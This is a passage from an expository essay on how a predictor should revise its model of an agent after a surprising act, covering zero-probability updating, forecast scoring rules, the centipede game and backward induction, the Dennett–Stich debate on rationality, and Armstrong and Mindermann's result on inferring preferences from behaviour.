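where P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is its probability overall. Here P(E) is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0, so the new probability that the mouse is hungry is 0/0, which isn't a number. As *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) explains, the probability of one event given another has a definition only if the other event had a positive probability. The predictor now has no probabilities for the two hypotheses, and so no forecast of what the mouse will do next.

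A predictor who allows for lapses can learn from the same surprise. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* can make rodents less afraid of cats. Suppose (the figures are invented) that one mouse in 1,000 is infected, that an infected mouse walks up to a cat 20% of the time, and that a healthy mouse does so once in 10,000 times. Then the probability that this mouse is infected is

0.001 × 0.2 / (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.67

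so a single observation has raised it from 0.1% to 67%.

If the predictor had begun by ruling out infection, the probability of infection would have stayed at 0, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability and anything times 0 is 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised giving a little probability even to the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. Otherwise, he said, an army of astronauts could return with samples of the cheese and not change your mind. He called this Cromwell's rule, because Oliver Cromwell had begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken.

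Lindley made an exception for logical truths, allowing probability 1 for statements such as 2 + 2 = 4. The exception doesn't cover the assumption that agents obey logic, because that is a claim about agents and not a truth of logic. A predictor can be certain that a contradiction is false without being certain that nobody will ever act on one.

A predictor can say that an event will "never" happen, giving it probability zero, and still have something to believe if it does. One way is to use Popper functions, which take conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them by dividing one probability by another. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) describes how an agent can use them to update on evidence that had probability zero. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* compares them with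 an ordered list of probability distributions. The predictor uses the first distribution until something happens that this distribution ruled out, then moves down to the next one that allowed for it. For the mouse, the next distribution might make infection likely.

This solves the problem of learning, provided that the predictor has written the rest of the list in advance, but it does not help with precautions. The lower distributions only break ties in decisions, so someone who uses such a list still won't pay a penny to guard against an act that the top distribution rules out.

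### Scoring forecasts of a rare act

Suppose an act occurs once in 10,000 cases. One predictor says "never" and gives it probability 0 each time. Another says "almost never" and gives it 0.0001. A common way to score them is to count each case as 1 if the act occurred and 0 if it didn't, square the difference between that number and the forecast, and add up the squares. (The average of these squares is called the Brier score.) The "never" predictor is exactly right 9,999 times and wrong by 1 once, for a total of 1. The "almost never" predictor's total is nearly the same, at 0.9999² + 9,999 × 0.0001², or 0.9999.

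The logarithmic score penalizes a predictor by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The "almost never" predictor gets a penalty of −ln(0.0001), about 9.2, when the act occurs. In each of the other 9,999 cases, its penalty is −ln(0.9999), about 0.0001. These add up to about 1.0, for a total of about 10.2. The "never" predictor gets no penalty in those 9,999 cases, but its penalty when the act occurs is −ln(0), which is infinite.

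Both scores are *proper*, meaning that predictors can expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. They differ in how heavily they penalize errors. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers an event that happens one time in ten. A forecast of 0 has an average squared error of 0.1 and a forecast of 1/4 has an error of 0.1125, so the forecast of 0 gets the better Brier score. Jewson thinks this is the wrong result, because 1/4 is only somewhat too high, while 0 rules out something that happens quite often.

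But an infinite penalty is awkward too, since one surprise cancels any number of good forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026), which is about training language models to forecast events, describes a version of the logarithmic score that treats any probability below 0.001 as if it were 0.001. The penalty is then never infinite, but the score is no longer proper:

| Total penalty over 10,000 cases | Forecast of 0 | Forecast of 0.0001 |
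|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Logarithmic | infinite | 10.2 |
| Logarithmic, with a floor of 0.001 | 6.9 | 7.9 |

With the floor, the "never" predictor does better, even though the "almost never" predictor has the frequency exactly right.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. Which applies depends on how someone will use the forecast.

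Suppose a guard forgets to lock a vault one night in 10,000, and thieves empty it each time. An automatic lock would cost the owner $5 a night. If the vault holds $20,000, the expected loss without the lock is $2 a night, so the owner shouldn't buy it under either prediction. If the vault holds $1 million, the expected loss is $100 a night, so the owner should buy it. An owner who trusted the "never" predictor would refuse the lock however much the vault held. The two predictions lead to different decisions when the possible loss is more than 10,000 times the cost of preventing it. Similarly, a bridge authority that held the survival assumption strictly would see no reason to build a suicide barrier.

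Jewson notes that people who know exactly which decision they face can compare forecasts by their effect on it, while others need a general measure. A predictor who doesn't know how people will use a forecast has good reason to avoid 0, because some of them may have a great deal to lose. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) links the logarithmic score to a gambler with logarithmic utility, who values every doubling of wealth equally. Forecasting 0 is like staking everything on the act not happening, and for this gambler losing everything is infinitely bad.

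### The centipede game

Game theorists run into the same division by zero when they ask what a player should believe after an opponent makes a move no rational player would make. The standard example is the centipede game, which the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players alternately choose to *take* or *pass*. Taking ends the game and gives the taker the larger share of the money on the table. Passing increases the total but lets the other player take next. The game theorist Ken Binmore named the game in 1987, with a 100-move version in mind, according to *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

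Here is a three-move version, with amounts from the start of a longer game that Levitt, List and Sadoff gave to chess players in *Checkmate* (2009).

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | $4 | $1 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | $2 | $8 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | $16 | $4 |
| Nobody takes | $8 | $32 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At move 3, Ann will take $16 rather than get $8. Bob can foresee this, so at move 2 he will take $8 rather than wait for $4. Ann can foresee that, so at move 1 she will take $4 rather than wait for $2. The game ends at once, although both players would have had more if it had gone on to move 3.

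The argument depends on what Bob would do at move 2. But he gets to move only if Ann has passed, and according to the argument a rational Ann never passes. If Bob was certain that she was rational and would take, he gave her pass probability zero, so he can't use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe after she passes. Perhaps she can't follow the argument and will pass again. If he thinks the chance of another pass is p, then passing is worth 32p + 4(1 − p) dollars to him. This is more than the $8 he gets by taking if p is greater than 1/7, so even a moderate suspicion that Ann is muddled makes passing his best move.

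If Ann expects her pass to make Bob suspicious, she may have a good reason to pass. By a similar calculation, passing is better for her than taking $4 if she thinks Bob has more than a 1/7 chance of passing. Her pass therefore doesn't prove that she is muddled, since a clever Ann might pass to look muddled and collect $16.

### The dispute over backward induction

Binmore questioned backward induction on these grounds in 1987. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he repeats his claim that if someone departed from the path that backward induction prescribes, rational players would not necessarily follow backward induction from then on. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden argued similarly in 1989, using the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players choose again and again whether to cooperate, and backward induction prescribes refusing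 from the first round. Pettit and Sugden argued that even if both players are rational and believe each other to be rational, a player thinking about an unexpected move can't assume that the other player would keep this belief after it. But the backward induction argument needs this assumption at every step.

On the other side, Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that players will reach the backward induction outcome if their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is rational, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Critics objected to the proof's assumption that players would choose rationally even at moves they know they will never reach. In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), Aumann therefore gave a second proof, for the centipede game alone, that assumes rationality only at the moves players actually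 reach.

For the three-move game, the second proof starts by supposing that rationality is common knowledge and the game reaches move 3. Ann will take there, and when Bob passed at move 2, he knew that she would. He gave up $8 for $4, which isn't rational, so the game can't reach move 3. Now suppose that it reaches move 2. Bob must take there, since the game can't reach move 3, and when Ann passed at move 1, she knew that he would. She gave up $4 for $2, which isn't rational either. So the game ends at move 1.

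This proof avoids the question of what Bob would believe after a pass, because it shows that if rationality is common knowledge, Ann doesn't pass. But knowledge here is stronger than certainty, since people can be certain of something false but can't know it. Suppose Bob is certain that Ann will take at move 1, and would conclude from a pass that she was muddled and would pass again. Ann realizes this, so she passes, he passes, and she takes $16. Both act rationally on their beliefs, and each was certain at the start that the other was rational. But Bob was wrong about what Ann would do, so they didn't have the common knowledge that Aumann's theorem requires.

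In the 1990s, Robert Stalnaker formalized this part of the dispute with models that specify what players believe and how they would revise their beliefs if something they had ruled out happened. Even if Bob is certain at the start that Ann is rational, that does not determine how he would revise his beliefs. Backward induction works if Bob would still expect Ann to choose rationally in future, whatever she had done so far, but he could be perfectly rational and not expect this. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed in 2001 that Aumann and Stalnaker reach different results because they interpret "what a player would do if the game got this far" differently.

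Backward induction can also work with less than common knowledge. In the three-move game, Bob only needs to know that Ann is rational, and Ann needs to know that Bob is rational and that he knows she is rational. Bob does not need to know what Ann knows about him. If he knew that too, he could work out that she would take at move 1, and a pass would contradict what he knew. *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* argues that players don't need common knowledge of rationality to reach the solution, and that adding that assumption makes the theory of the game inconsistent at some point.

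Aumann's theorem is therefore correct, but it doesn't justify assigning zero probability to a pass when forecasting real people. That would require the predictor to know that the players had common knowledge of their rationality, and a pass would show that they didn't.

### The trembling hand

In 1975, the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a way to keep every act possible. He supposed that whenever players choose a move, there is a small chance that their hand trembles and they make a different one. He treated perfect rationality as the limit of imperfect rationality as the chance of a slip shrinks to zero. In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria in games with such slips as the chance of a slip shrinks to zero.

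Suppose that Ann and Bob both mean to take but pass by mistake 1% of the time. Because Ann now has a nonzero chance of passing, Bob can use Bayes' rule when she does, and he concludes that she passed by mistake. Her mistakes are independent, so there is still only a 1% chance that she will pass at move 3. Passing is therefore worth $4.28 to Bob, and he should take $8. Passing at move 1 is worth $2.14 to Ann, so she should take $4, and the backward induction argument still works.

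But the result depends on the assumption that slips at different moves are independent. Suppose Bob also thinks there is a 1% chance that Ann always passes. When she passes, it is about equally likely that she slipped or that she always passes. He then puts the chance of another pass at just over 50%, so he should pass too. If he thinks that only one person in a million always passes, a slip is much more likely and he should take. Even in the limit where both chances shrink to zero, Bob's belief depends on which shrinks faster.

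In a long game, it soon becomes hard to believe that every pass was an independent slip. When Bob makes the 50th move of a 100-move centipede, Ann has already passed 25 times. If each slip has a 1% chance, the probability of 25 accidental passes is 1 in 10⁵⁰. If Bob had initially thought there was even a one-in-a-billion chance that Ann likes passing, he should now be almost certain that she does. So the trembling hand ensures that Bob has something to believe after any move, but it doesn't determine which of his assumptions about Ann he should change.

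### What people do in the centipede game

McKelvey and Palfrey ran the first experiment in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (1992). According to the economics teaching site EconPort, the first player took the money at once in 7% of the four-move games and 1% of the six-move games. With higher stakes, the figure was 15%.

McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that players think there is a small chance that their opponent is an altruist. Suppose that in Ann and Bob's game, one Ann in a hundred is an altruist who always passes, and that nobody moves by mistake. If selfish Anns never passed, Bob would take any pass as a sign of altruism and pass in turn, so a selfish Ann would gain by passing. If they always passed, a pass would tell him nothing and he would take. In equilibrium, selfish Anns pass about 6% of the time. Then about seven Anns in a hundred pass and one of the seven is an altruist,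 which makes Bob indifferent between taking and passing. If he passes one time in seven, selfish Anns are indifferent too. So the share of selfish players who pass may be much larger than the share of players who are altruists.

Chess players seemed the people most likely to reason backwards. In a field experiment reported in *Field centipedes* (Palacios-Huerta and Volij, 2009), 69% of chess players who moved first against other chess players stopped the game at once, including all 26 grandmasters. In the laboratory, students stopped at once ten times as often against chess players as against other students, which suggests that beliefs about the opponent matter.

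Levitt and colleagues repeated the field experiment with chess players at two American tournaments in 2008. Only 4 of the 102 players who moved first stopped at once, and none of the 16 grandmasters among them did. That is 3.9%, compared with 69% in the earlier experiment. Each pair also played two other games together, but this can't explain the difference, because only 1.9% of first movers stopped at once when the pair played the centipede game first. Levitt and colleagues didn't tell players that their opponents were chess players, though most probably assumed it. They also point out that tournament players often cooperate, for example by agreeing to a draw or sharing prize money. One grandmaster said that he would have stopped against an enemy but could trust a friend. None of this clearly explains the gap, so neither figure is a safe forecast for the next group of chess players.

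The other games show that the players who passed could reason backwards. In one, two players take turns to add a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. A player who leaves the total at 90 can be sure of winning, as can one who leaves it at 80, 70 and so on back to 10. In 57% of games, one of the players reached 10 and made no mistake afterwards. When players could add any number up to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13% of games were played perfectly from the start. Fifteen people played both versions without a mistake. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed.

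Players who passed at the first move also earned $44.85 on average, when they could have stopped with $4. A selfish player with accurate beliefs about the others would therefore have passed. But beliefs can't explain why, at the sixth and last move, 7 of the 19 players who reached it passed and gave up $64. They must have wanted something besides money for themselves, such as to repay their partner's generosity.

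Hu and colleagues note that many experiments, with different payoffs, game lengths and groups of people, have confirmed that players depart from backward induction. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) found that play over ten rounds moved somewhat faster towards stopping at once. Hu and colleagues had people play six versions of the game and found that players passed for longer when they had to choose their stopping point in advance. To explain this, Hu and colleagues combined a form of the exponential choice rule with a model in which each player thinks the others are less sophisticated.

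The way a game ends affects how people play, even when backward induction implies that nobody should reach the end. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) compared two six-move games. If both players passed at every move, they got nothing in one game (played by 164 people) and split the money equally in the other (played by 162). Backward induction implies that the first player should take the money immediately in both. In the game that ended with nothing, the chance that a player would take the money rose by about 12 percentage points with each move. In the game that ended with an equal split, it stayed at around 20%, and many more pairs passed at every move. The proportion of equal-split games that ended at the first move fell from 30% in the first round to 15% in the second.

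"Almost never" can be a bad forecast too. In the tournament experiment, 98 of the 102 first players passed. A predictor who had given each of them a 1% chance of passing would have had a total logarithmic penalty of about 451, compared with about 71 for someone who knew nothing and gave each a 50% chance.

But a predictor who starts with "almost never" can change the forecast as the results come in. Suppose the predictor is 99% sure that people pass 1% of the time, but leaves a 1% chance that they pass 95% of the time. After one player passes, the probability of the 95% rate rises to 49%, and after a second player passes, it rises to 99%.

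## Deciding what to revise when a prediction fails

After two surprises in the centipede game, the predictor knew what to change because the only thing in doubt was how often people pass. After most failures, more than one assumption could be wrong. If a woman who hates getting wet walks out into a storm, perhaps she didn't know it was raining, or she wanted something else more than to stay dry, or she didn't think. All three explanations fit what she did, but they lead to different predictions about what she will do next.

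### What people change first

In 1971, Dennett described the order in which he thinks people make these repairs. They first check whether they ascribed the wrong information or goals to the agent. They may conclude that he didn't hear, doesn't know English, or cares less about the result than they supposed. They question whether he is rational only if this fails. In extreme cases, they stop predicting him from his beliefs and desires. They can then use a kind of design stance if they have seen enough of how he responds to things. Dennett's example is an asylum attendant managing a patient who obsessively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests.

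Suppose again that the mouse walks up to the cat. Following this order, the predictor first assumes that the mouse didn't see the cat, then that it has young to protect on that side, then that it saw the danger but failed to draw the conclusion, and last that it has the parasite that makes rodents less afraid of cats. The predictor starts with the mouse's eyesight because it can then keep everything else it believed about the mouse, whereas deciding that the mouse can't put two beliefs together would cast doubt on every other forecast about it.

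A predictor can move gradually from one stance to another. Dennett imagines a creature that follows *modus ponens* on some subjects but not others. The predictor can stop crediting it with the general rule and instead credit it with a separate rule for each subject on which it reasons well. As the predictor makes more of these revisions, the forecasts depend more on a list of what this creature does in each kind of case and less on what it would be rational to do.

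A predictor who follows Dennett's order may never question whether the agent is rational, because they first look for missing information or a hidden goal that would make the act rational, and they can nearly always find one.

### The speaker who contradicts himself

Agents that talk raise a further difficulty. Dennett observes that when we trick a mouse into a stupid belief, we still explain what it does by that belief. We are more guarded about a duckling that follows the first moving thing it sees, and put "believes" in quotation marks when we say it believes the thing is its mother. With people, we tolerate irrational beliefs by treating each person as the authority on what they believe.

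A man who sincerely contradicts himself can't be both rational and right about what he believes. The predictor has to drop one of those two assumptions, and Dennett concludes that there is "no coherent Intentional description of such an impasse".

He thinks more evidence wouldn't help. If the man looks into his own mind and reports what he finds, we have to decide again whether to take his word for it. A brain scanner that predicted every sentence the man would agree to wouldn't help either. Unless those sentences were reasonable and consistent enough to count as beliefs, the scanner would only have found what makes him say yes.

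Dennett also doesn't think that lowering the standard of consistency would help. He compared this to adding an Official Tolerance Rule for illegal moves to chess. A beginner caught making an illegal move has to take it back, even if beginners average three a game. Similarly, no rule excuses a man from criticism when he refuses to accept a consequence of what he has just said.

This explains why a contradiction is a fault, but it doesn't follow that we can't describe one. "She moved her rook diagonally because she mistook it for a bishop" uses the language of chess to describe an illegal move. It also lets us predict that she will be surprised when her opponent objects. Dennett says that to predict what poor players do, we must stop talking about chess moves and talk about their habits of pushing bits of wood around a board. For this player, we would then lose the most useful thing we know,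 which is that she mistook her rook for a bishop.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich replied in 1981 that Dennett was "just wrong" about what people do when a prediction fails. In his example, a neighbourhood boy sells him lemonade and gives him two cents too little in change. Stich first assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, the kind of revision that Dennett puts third. He doesn't assume that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that the boy wants to cheat him.

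Stich's other example is the reasoning puzzles of the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. In the best known, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are, say, E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back? The answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In one group of 128 university students, five got this right. Most of the others chose the E and the 4, or the E alone. When students get it wrong, nobody first suspects that they misheard the instructions or wanted to fail. Because the same two wrong answers keep turning up, a predictor who knows about them can forecast the mistake.

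Most mistakes are familiar ones, but Stich thinks Dennett had stranger failures in mind. If someone seems to have made a mistake that we can't imagine making ourselves, we start to look for an odd belief or a secret motive, as people would with Otto, who saw the red light and didn't order the evacuation. If such mistakes multiply, we may stop ascribing beliefs to that person.

Stich also finds the claim about the impasse ambiguous. If "intentional description" means a description of an ideally rational system, then by definition no such description fits a man who contradicts himself. If it means ordinary talk of belief and desire, the claim is false, since nobody has trouble understanding that a man has miscalculated his bank balance.

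### Giving each explanation a weight

The predictor can use Bayes' rule to compare the possible revisions without putting them in a fixed order. Suppose lemonade costs 10 cents and the customer pays with a quarter, so the boy owes 15 cents, but he hands over 13. To weigh each explanation, the predictor multiplies its prior probability by the probability that the boy would hand over exactly 13 cents if it were true. The figures below are invented.

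| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of this change if true | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is bad at sums | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| He is cheating | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| He thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 |

The weights add up to 0.01101. Dividing each by this total gives a 91% chance that the boy slipped and a 9% chance that he cheated. The false belief about quarters gets about one chance in a thousand, even though it predicts the wrong change perfectly.

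The strict reading of the logic assumption removes the first row. If the boy believes that a quarter is 25 cents and that lemonade costs 10, he must also believe that he owes 15, because it follows. The two remaining weights add up to 0.00101, and the chance that he is cheating rises to 99%. Nothing about the boy's honesty has changed, and the chance rises only because the predictor has ruled out a subtraction mistake.

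The error can get worse with more evidence. Suppose that the next customer also pays with a quarter and gets two cents too *much* change. A boy who is bad at sums might do this one time in ten, and a cheat perhaps one time in a thousand, to win trust. A boy who thought that a quarter was worth 23 cents would never do it. Someone who had kept all three explanations would now be 99.9% sure that the boy is bad at sums. The strict predictor has only one explanation left and becomes certain that he is a cheat, even though a cheat would rarely give too much change.

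Dennett's order is right for some agents. If the person at the till is an experienced bank cashier, the weight for a slip might be 0.0001 instead of 0.01. With the other weights unchanged, the probability of cheating is then 90%. Choosing what to revise first therefore means predicting which kinds of failure are common, so the order should change with the agent and the task. To set the weights for the child, the predictor needs to know how hard subtraction is for a child of that age. Cherniak's minimal rationality also requires this kind of knowledge.

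### Dennett's answer

In *Making Sense of Ourselves*, Dennett (1981) answered Stich by asking what the boy who gave too little change will do when the customer points out the mistake. We expect him to look surprised, blush, apologize and hand over the two cents. We expect surprise because we think he believed he had given the right change, blushing because we think he doesn't want to cheat or look like a cheat, and payment because we think he knows he owes the money. These predictions all treat him as a rational agent and his mistake as an exception in behavior that otherwise makes sense.

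This is a good description of how we understand a slip, and the customer can use it as a test, since a boy who really thought that quarters were worth 23 cents would argue instead of blushing. But accepting it means granting much of what Stich wanted. The customer has to conclude that the boy got his sum wrong before expecting him to blush, and the strict reading doesn't allow that explanation.

It is still unclear exactly what the boy believed as he counted out the coins. He may have believed that 25 minus 10 is 13, but he would deny it a moment later. He may instead have believed that he owed 15 cents and was handing over 15, but he could see the coins. Perhaps, as Dennett held in *True Believers*, there is no fact of the matter. The customer can predict that the boy will apologize without knowing which belief he held, or whether he held either.

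In the same paper, Dennett used "rational" as a general term of approval for good ways of thinking, whatever they turn out to be, and denied that he meant logically consistent or deductively closed. In this sense, a boy who subtracts quickly and is occasionally wrong might be more rational than one who checks every sum five times while customers wait. But a predictor who doesn't yet know which ways of thinking are good can't predict much by assuming that an agent is rational.

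### The hard line and the soft line

Stich sorts Dennett's defences into two kinds. In the hard line, Dennett keeps the ideal of perfect rationality, plays down the difference between ideal agents and people, and leaves people's lapses to the design and physical stances. He acknowledged that chess players say things like "You watch! He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen". But he called such forecasts "loose-jointed" generalizations about human weakness, and thought that supporting them rigorously would turn them into design-stance predictions.

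Stich takes an example from Dennett that supports part of this. Two imaginary robots, Ruth and Sally, match a woman called Mary so well that a predictor can ascribe all her beliefs and desires to them. Ruth works the same way inside as Mary does. Sally gets the same results by a different method, so her delays and errors may not match Mary's. We can't tell from the beliefs and desires alone who will make which mistake.

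Stich objects that the hard line, which holds that only ideal reasoners have beliefs, would make a whole field of psychology incoherent. Psychologists who study reasoning describe their findings by saying what people believed and what they wrongly inferred from it.

A defender of the hard line could argue that natural selection has kept the difference small. Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one berry may do well to treat every similar berry as poisonous. Most of the beliefs it forms this way will be false, but they will do it little harm where other food is plentiful, and one of them may save its life. A predictor who assumed that the animal wants to survive and reasons soundly would expect it to eat the safe berries. Dennett could reply that "rational" just means whatever selection favours. Stich points out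 that logic and decision theory would then no longer tell the predictor what an agent ought to believe. The predictor would have to study the animal's body, surroundings and history, which the intentional stance was supposed to make unnecessary.

The soft line changes the ideal instead. The predictor starts with a perfect reasoner, then describes reasoners with particular limits of memory or reasoning, and tests by experiment which one best predicts a given person or species. The models of short-sighted planners in mazes work this way. Stich quotes a 1981 paper in which Dennett comes close to accepting this. Dennett writes there that people correct their forecasts by experience, rather than sitting in the dark like "mad Leibnizian rationalists" and working out what their neighbours must believe. But he holds that they are still correcting a framework of ideal rationality.

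Stich much prefers the soft line, though he doubts that the ideal contributes anything to it. Richard Dub, in a chapter of *Content and Consciousness Revisited*, similarly argues that the intentional stance should not assume rationality, which he treats as something psychologists might discover. He accepts that merely calling people irrational predicts nothing, which is why interpreters avoid it. But an interpreter who knows *how* they are irrational can predict a great deal. Suppose the speakers of an unknown language use a word just as we use "and", except that they make mistakes when one of the sentences it joins is hard to think about. An interpreter who notices the pattern can translate the word as "and" and also predict the mistakes.

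### Measuring others against ourselves

Stich proposes that we measure other people against ourselves rather than against the ideal. When we say that the boy believes a quarter is worth 25 cents, we mean roughly that he is in a state like the one that would lead us to say "a quarter is worth 25 cents". Part of the likeness is that he would draw similar inferences from it. We also get sums wrong, so a boy who gets them wrong is still enough like us for us to say what he believes. But if he inferred from the price of lemonade that he ought to bury the coins, we would hesitate to say what he believed about them.

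The proposal supports one side of an older dispute about how to interpret other people. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that an interpreter must follow a principle of charity, which means interpreting the speaker as consistent and mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl" (a similar boat with its rear mast in a different place), he may be right about the boat but use "yawl" to mean what we call a ketch.

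In 1973, Richard Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, which tells the interpreter to ascribe beliefs and desires that are connected to one another and to the world much as our own are, even if some of the beliefs are false. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man he can see with a martini glass is drinking water and isn't a philosopher. The one man who really has a martini is in the garden, out of Paul's sight, and happens to be a philosopher. An interpreter who wanted only to make Paul's remark true would take it to be about the man in the garden. Under the principle of humanity, Paul is talking about the man in front of him and is wrong, as any of us would be in his place.

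At the lemonade stand, an interpreter who only tried to attribute as few false beliefs as possible would have to conclude that the boy is a thief. A cheat knows what a quarter is worth and does the sum correctly, so he has fewer false beliefs than a boy who miscounts. Davidson wouldn't have accepted this conclusion, since he came to stress that the aim of interpretation is to understand people, not to agree with them as often as possible. Under the principle of humanity, the interpreter would conclude that the boy miscounted, because most of us remember being bad at sums.

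Stich also objects to relying on ideals because we often have no idea what an agent ought to believe. Should Descartes have believed his theory that whirlpools of matter carry the planets round? When a fly passes, should a frog believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or only that something tasty will follow if it flicks its tongue? The choice may not matter much for predicting the frog's next move. But a rule for ascribing the beliefs the frog ought to have is of little use if we can't say what those beliefs are.

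Comparing others with ourselves has its own limits. Stich accepts that intentional explanation then doesn't extend to the "exotic and the insane". The creatures on the distant planet are so exotic that travellers who could only ask what they would do in the creatures' place would have nothing to go on. Dennett's travellers can at least ask what would help the creatures live and multiply. Even with people, if I wonder what I would believe in a situation I have never been in, I may have to work out what the evidence there would support, which again raises the question of what someone ought to believe.

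### A concept with limits

In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) suggested another way to think about the impasse. He held that concepts like belief have a meaning only within approximate theories. A philosopher who asks whether someone has a certain belief in every conceivable state of the world is pushing the concept beyond the range in which the theory works. Outside that range, the ordinary meaning of the word doesn't settle how to apply it, so people have to improvise. Some conclude that the word never meant anything, which McCarthy thought unjustified.

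He later made a similar point about electronics. The maker of a component that stores one bit specifies what it will do if the voltages arrive in the right order. The data sheet doesn't cover other cases, in which two units may behave differently. Engineers still build computers out of these components. Similarly, we might say that the boy believes he owes 15 cents, and usually predict what he does from that, even if we can't say what he believes at the moment he miscounts.

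McCarthy also denied that every malfunction forces the predictor to adopt the physical stance. If an alarm clock runs slow, you can work out when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. He thought that people's malfunctions are often predictable too, when they come from false beliefs or from stubbornly pursuing a subgoal that now conflicts with the main goal. For example, a traveller determined to use a discount voucher may miss the flight while looking for the right shop. A friend could predict this without knowing anything about the traveller's brain.

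McCarthy thought Dennett required too complete a set of beliefs and desires before ascribing any, perhaps because Dennett had to persuade sceptics that ascribing them was worthwhile. McCarthy compared this to starting the number system at 2 to convince people that numbers are useful. He was willing to count a thermostat as a very simple case, like the number 1, and wasn't sure that ascribing beliefs always requires ascribing goals.

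### Telling what an agent wants from what it gets wrong

The weights at the lemonade stand came from what the customer already knew about children and honesty. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that a predictor without such knowledge can't, in general, make up for it by watching an agent for long enough and choosing the simplest explanation of its behavior.

Call the boy's complete pattern of behaviour π, including what he would do in situations that never arise. To explain π, the predictor looks for a pair: a reward function R, which gives a number for how much the boy wants each outcome, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour, mistakes included. A pair fits if p(R) = π. There are always several:

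| What he wants (R) | How he acts on it (p) |
|---|---|
| To give the right change | Sensibly, but with mistakes in subtraction |
| To do exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| To give the wrong change | By choosing what he wants least, with the same mistakes |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

Changing two signs in the first row gives the third. Let −R be the reward function that reverses everything the boy wants, and let −p be the planner that reverses whatever reward function it receives and then acts as p would. The two reversals cancel, so −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π.

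More observation can't show which of these pairs is correct, because they predict the same behavior from the boy in every situation. An apology doesn't help, since apologizing is part of π. In the second row, he apologizes because he wants to.

Armstrong and Mindermann then asked whether simplicity could be used to choose between the pairs. The usual measure of how complicated something is, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any pair that fits, such as the sensible one in the first row, a program that contains p and R can compute π by running p on R. Adding a few fixed lines that say "want whatever π prescribes, and do it" turns this into a program for the second row. So the second row can be at most those few lines more complicated than the first, however complicated the boy is. The same is true of the other two. Armstrong and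 Mindermann also argued less formally that the sensible pair is likely to be more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify where the boy's wants end and his mistakes begin.

If a predictor only wants forecasts and knows π completely, it doesn't matter which row it accepts, because every row gives the same forecasts. But real predictors see only a few sales, and the rows then lead to different forecasts. If someone lends the boy a calculator, a predictor who accepts the first row will expect the right change, while one who thinks he wanted to hand over 13 cents will expect 13 cents again.

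*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong, 2019) distinguishes the intentional stance, which people use to predict an agent, from a "preference stance", which they use to work out what the agent wants so that they can help it. An answer that is good for one purpose can be bad for the other. Armstrong imagines an AI that predicts human beings perfectly and concludes that they are fully rational. He writes that this AI "would not be wrong", but it would be a poor guide to what people would thank it for.

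The commenter Veedrac objected that the proof compares abstract pairs, not physical people. Even if simplicity can't separate (p, R) from (−p, −R), it might still separate a person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong replied that an agent's preferences are an interpretation, not a fact about the world. They feel like a fact because evolution has equipped people to interpret one another in the same way. In his view, we predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place. This is easy for us but would be complicated for a machine that had to do it from scratch, just as "Thor is angry" is a simple explanation of thunder only for someone who already understands anger.

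Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that the proof would show too much, because the same reasoning applies to physics. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions. They could always replace these with a single "law" that produces the whole history whatever the starting conditions, and this description would never be more than a few lines longer. Yet physicists do find laws, and few people conclude that simplicity doesn't help them. The comparison weakens the argument that simplicity must favor the absurd pairs, but it doesn't refute the theorem or show the predictor which pair is right.

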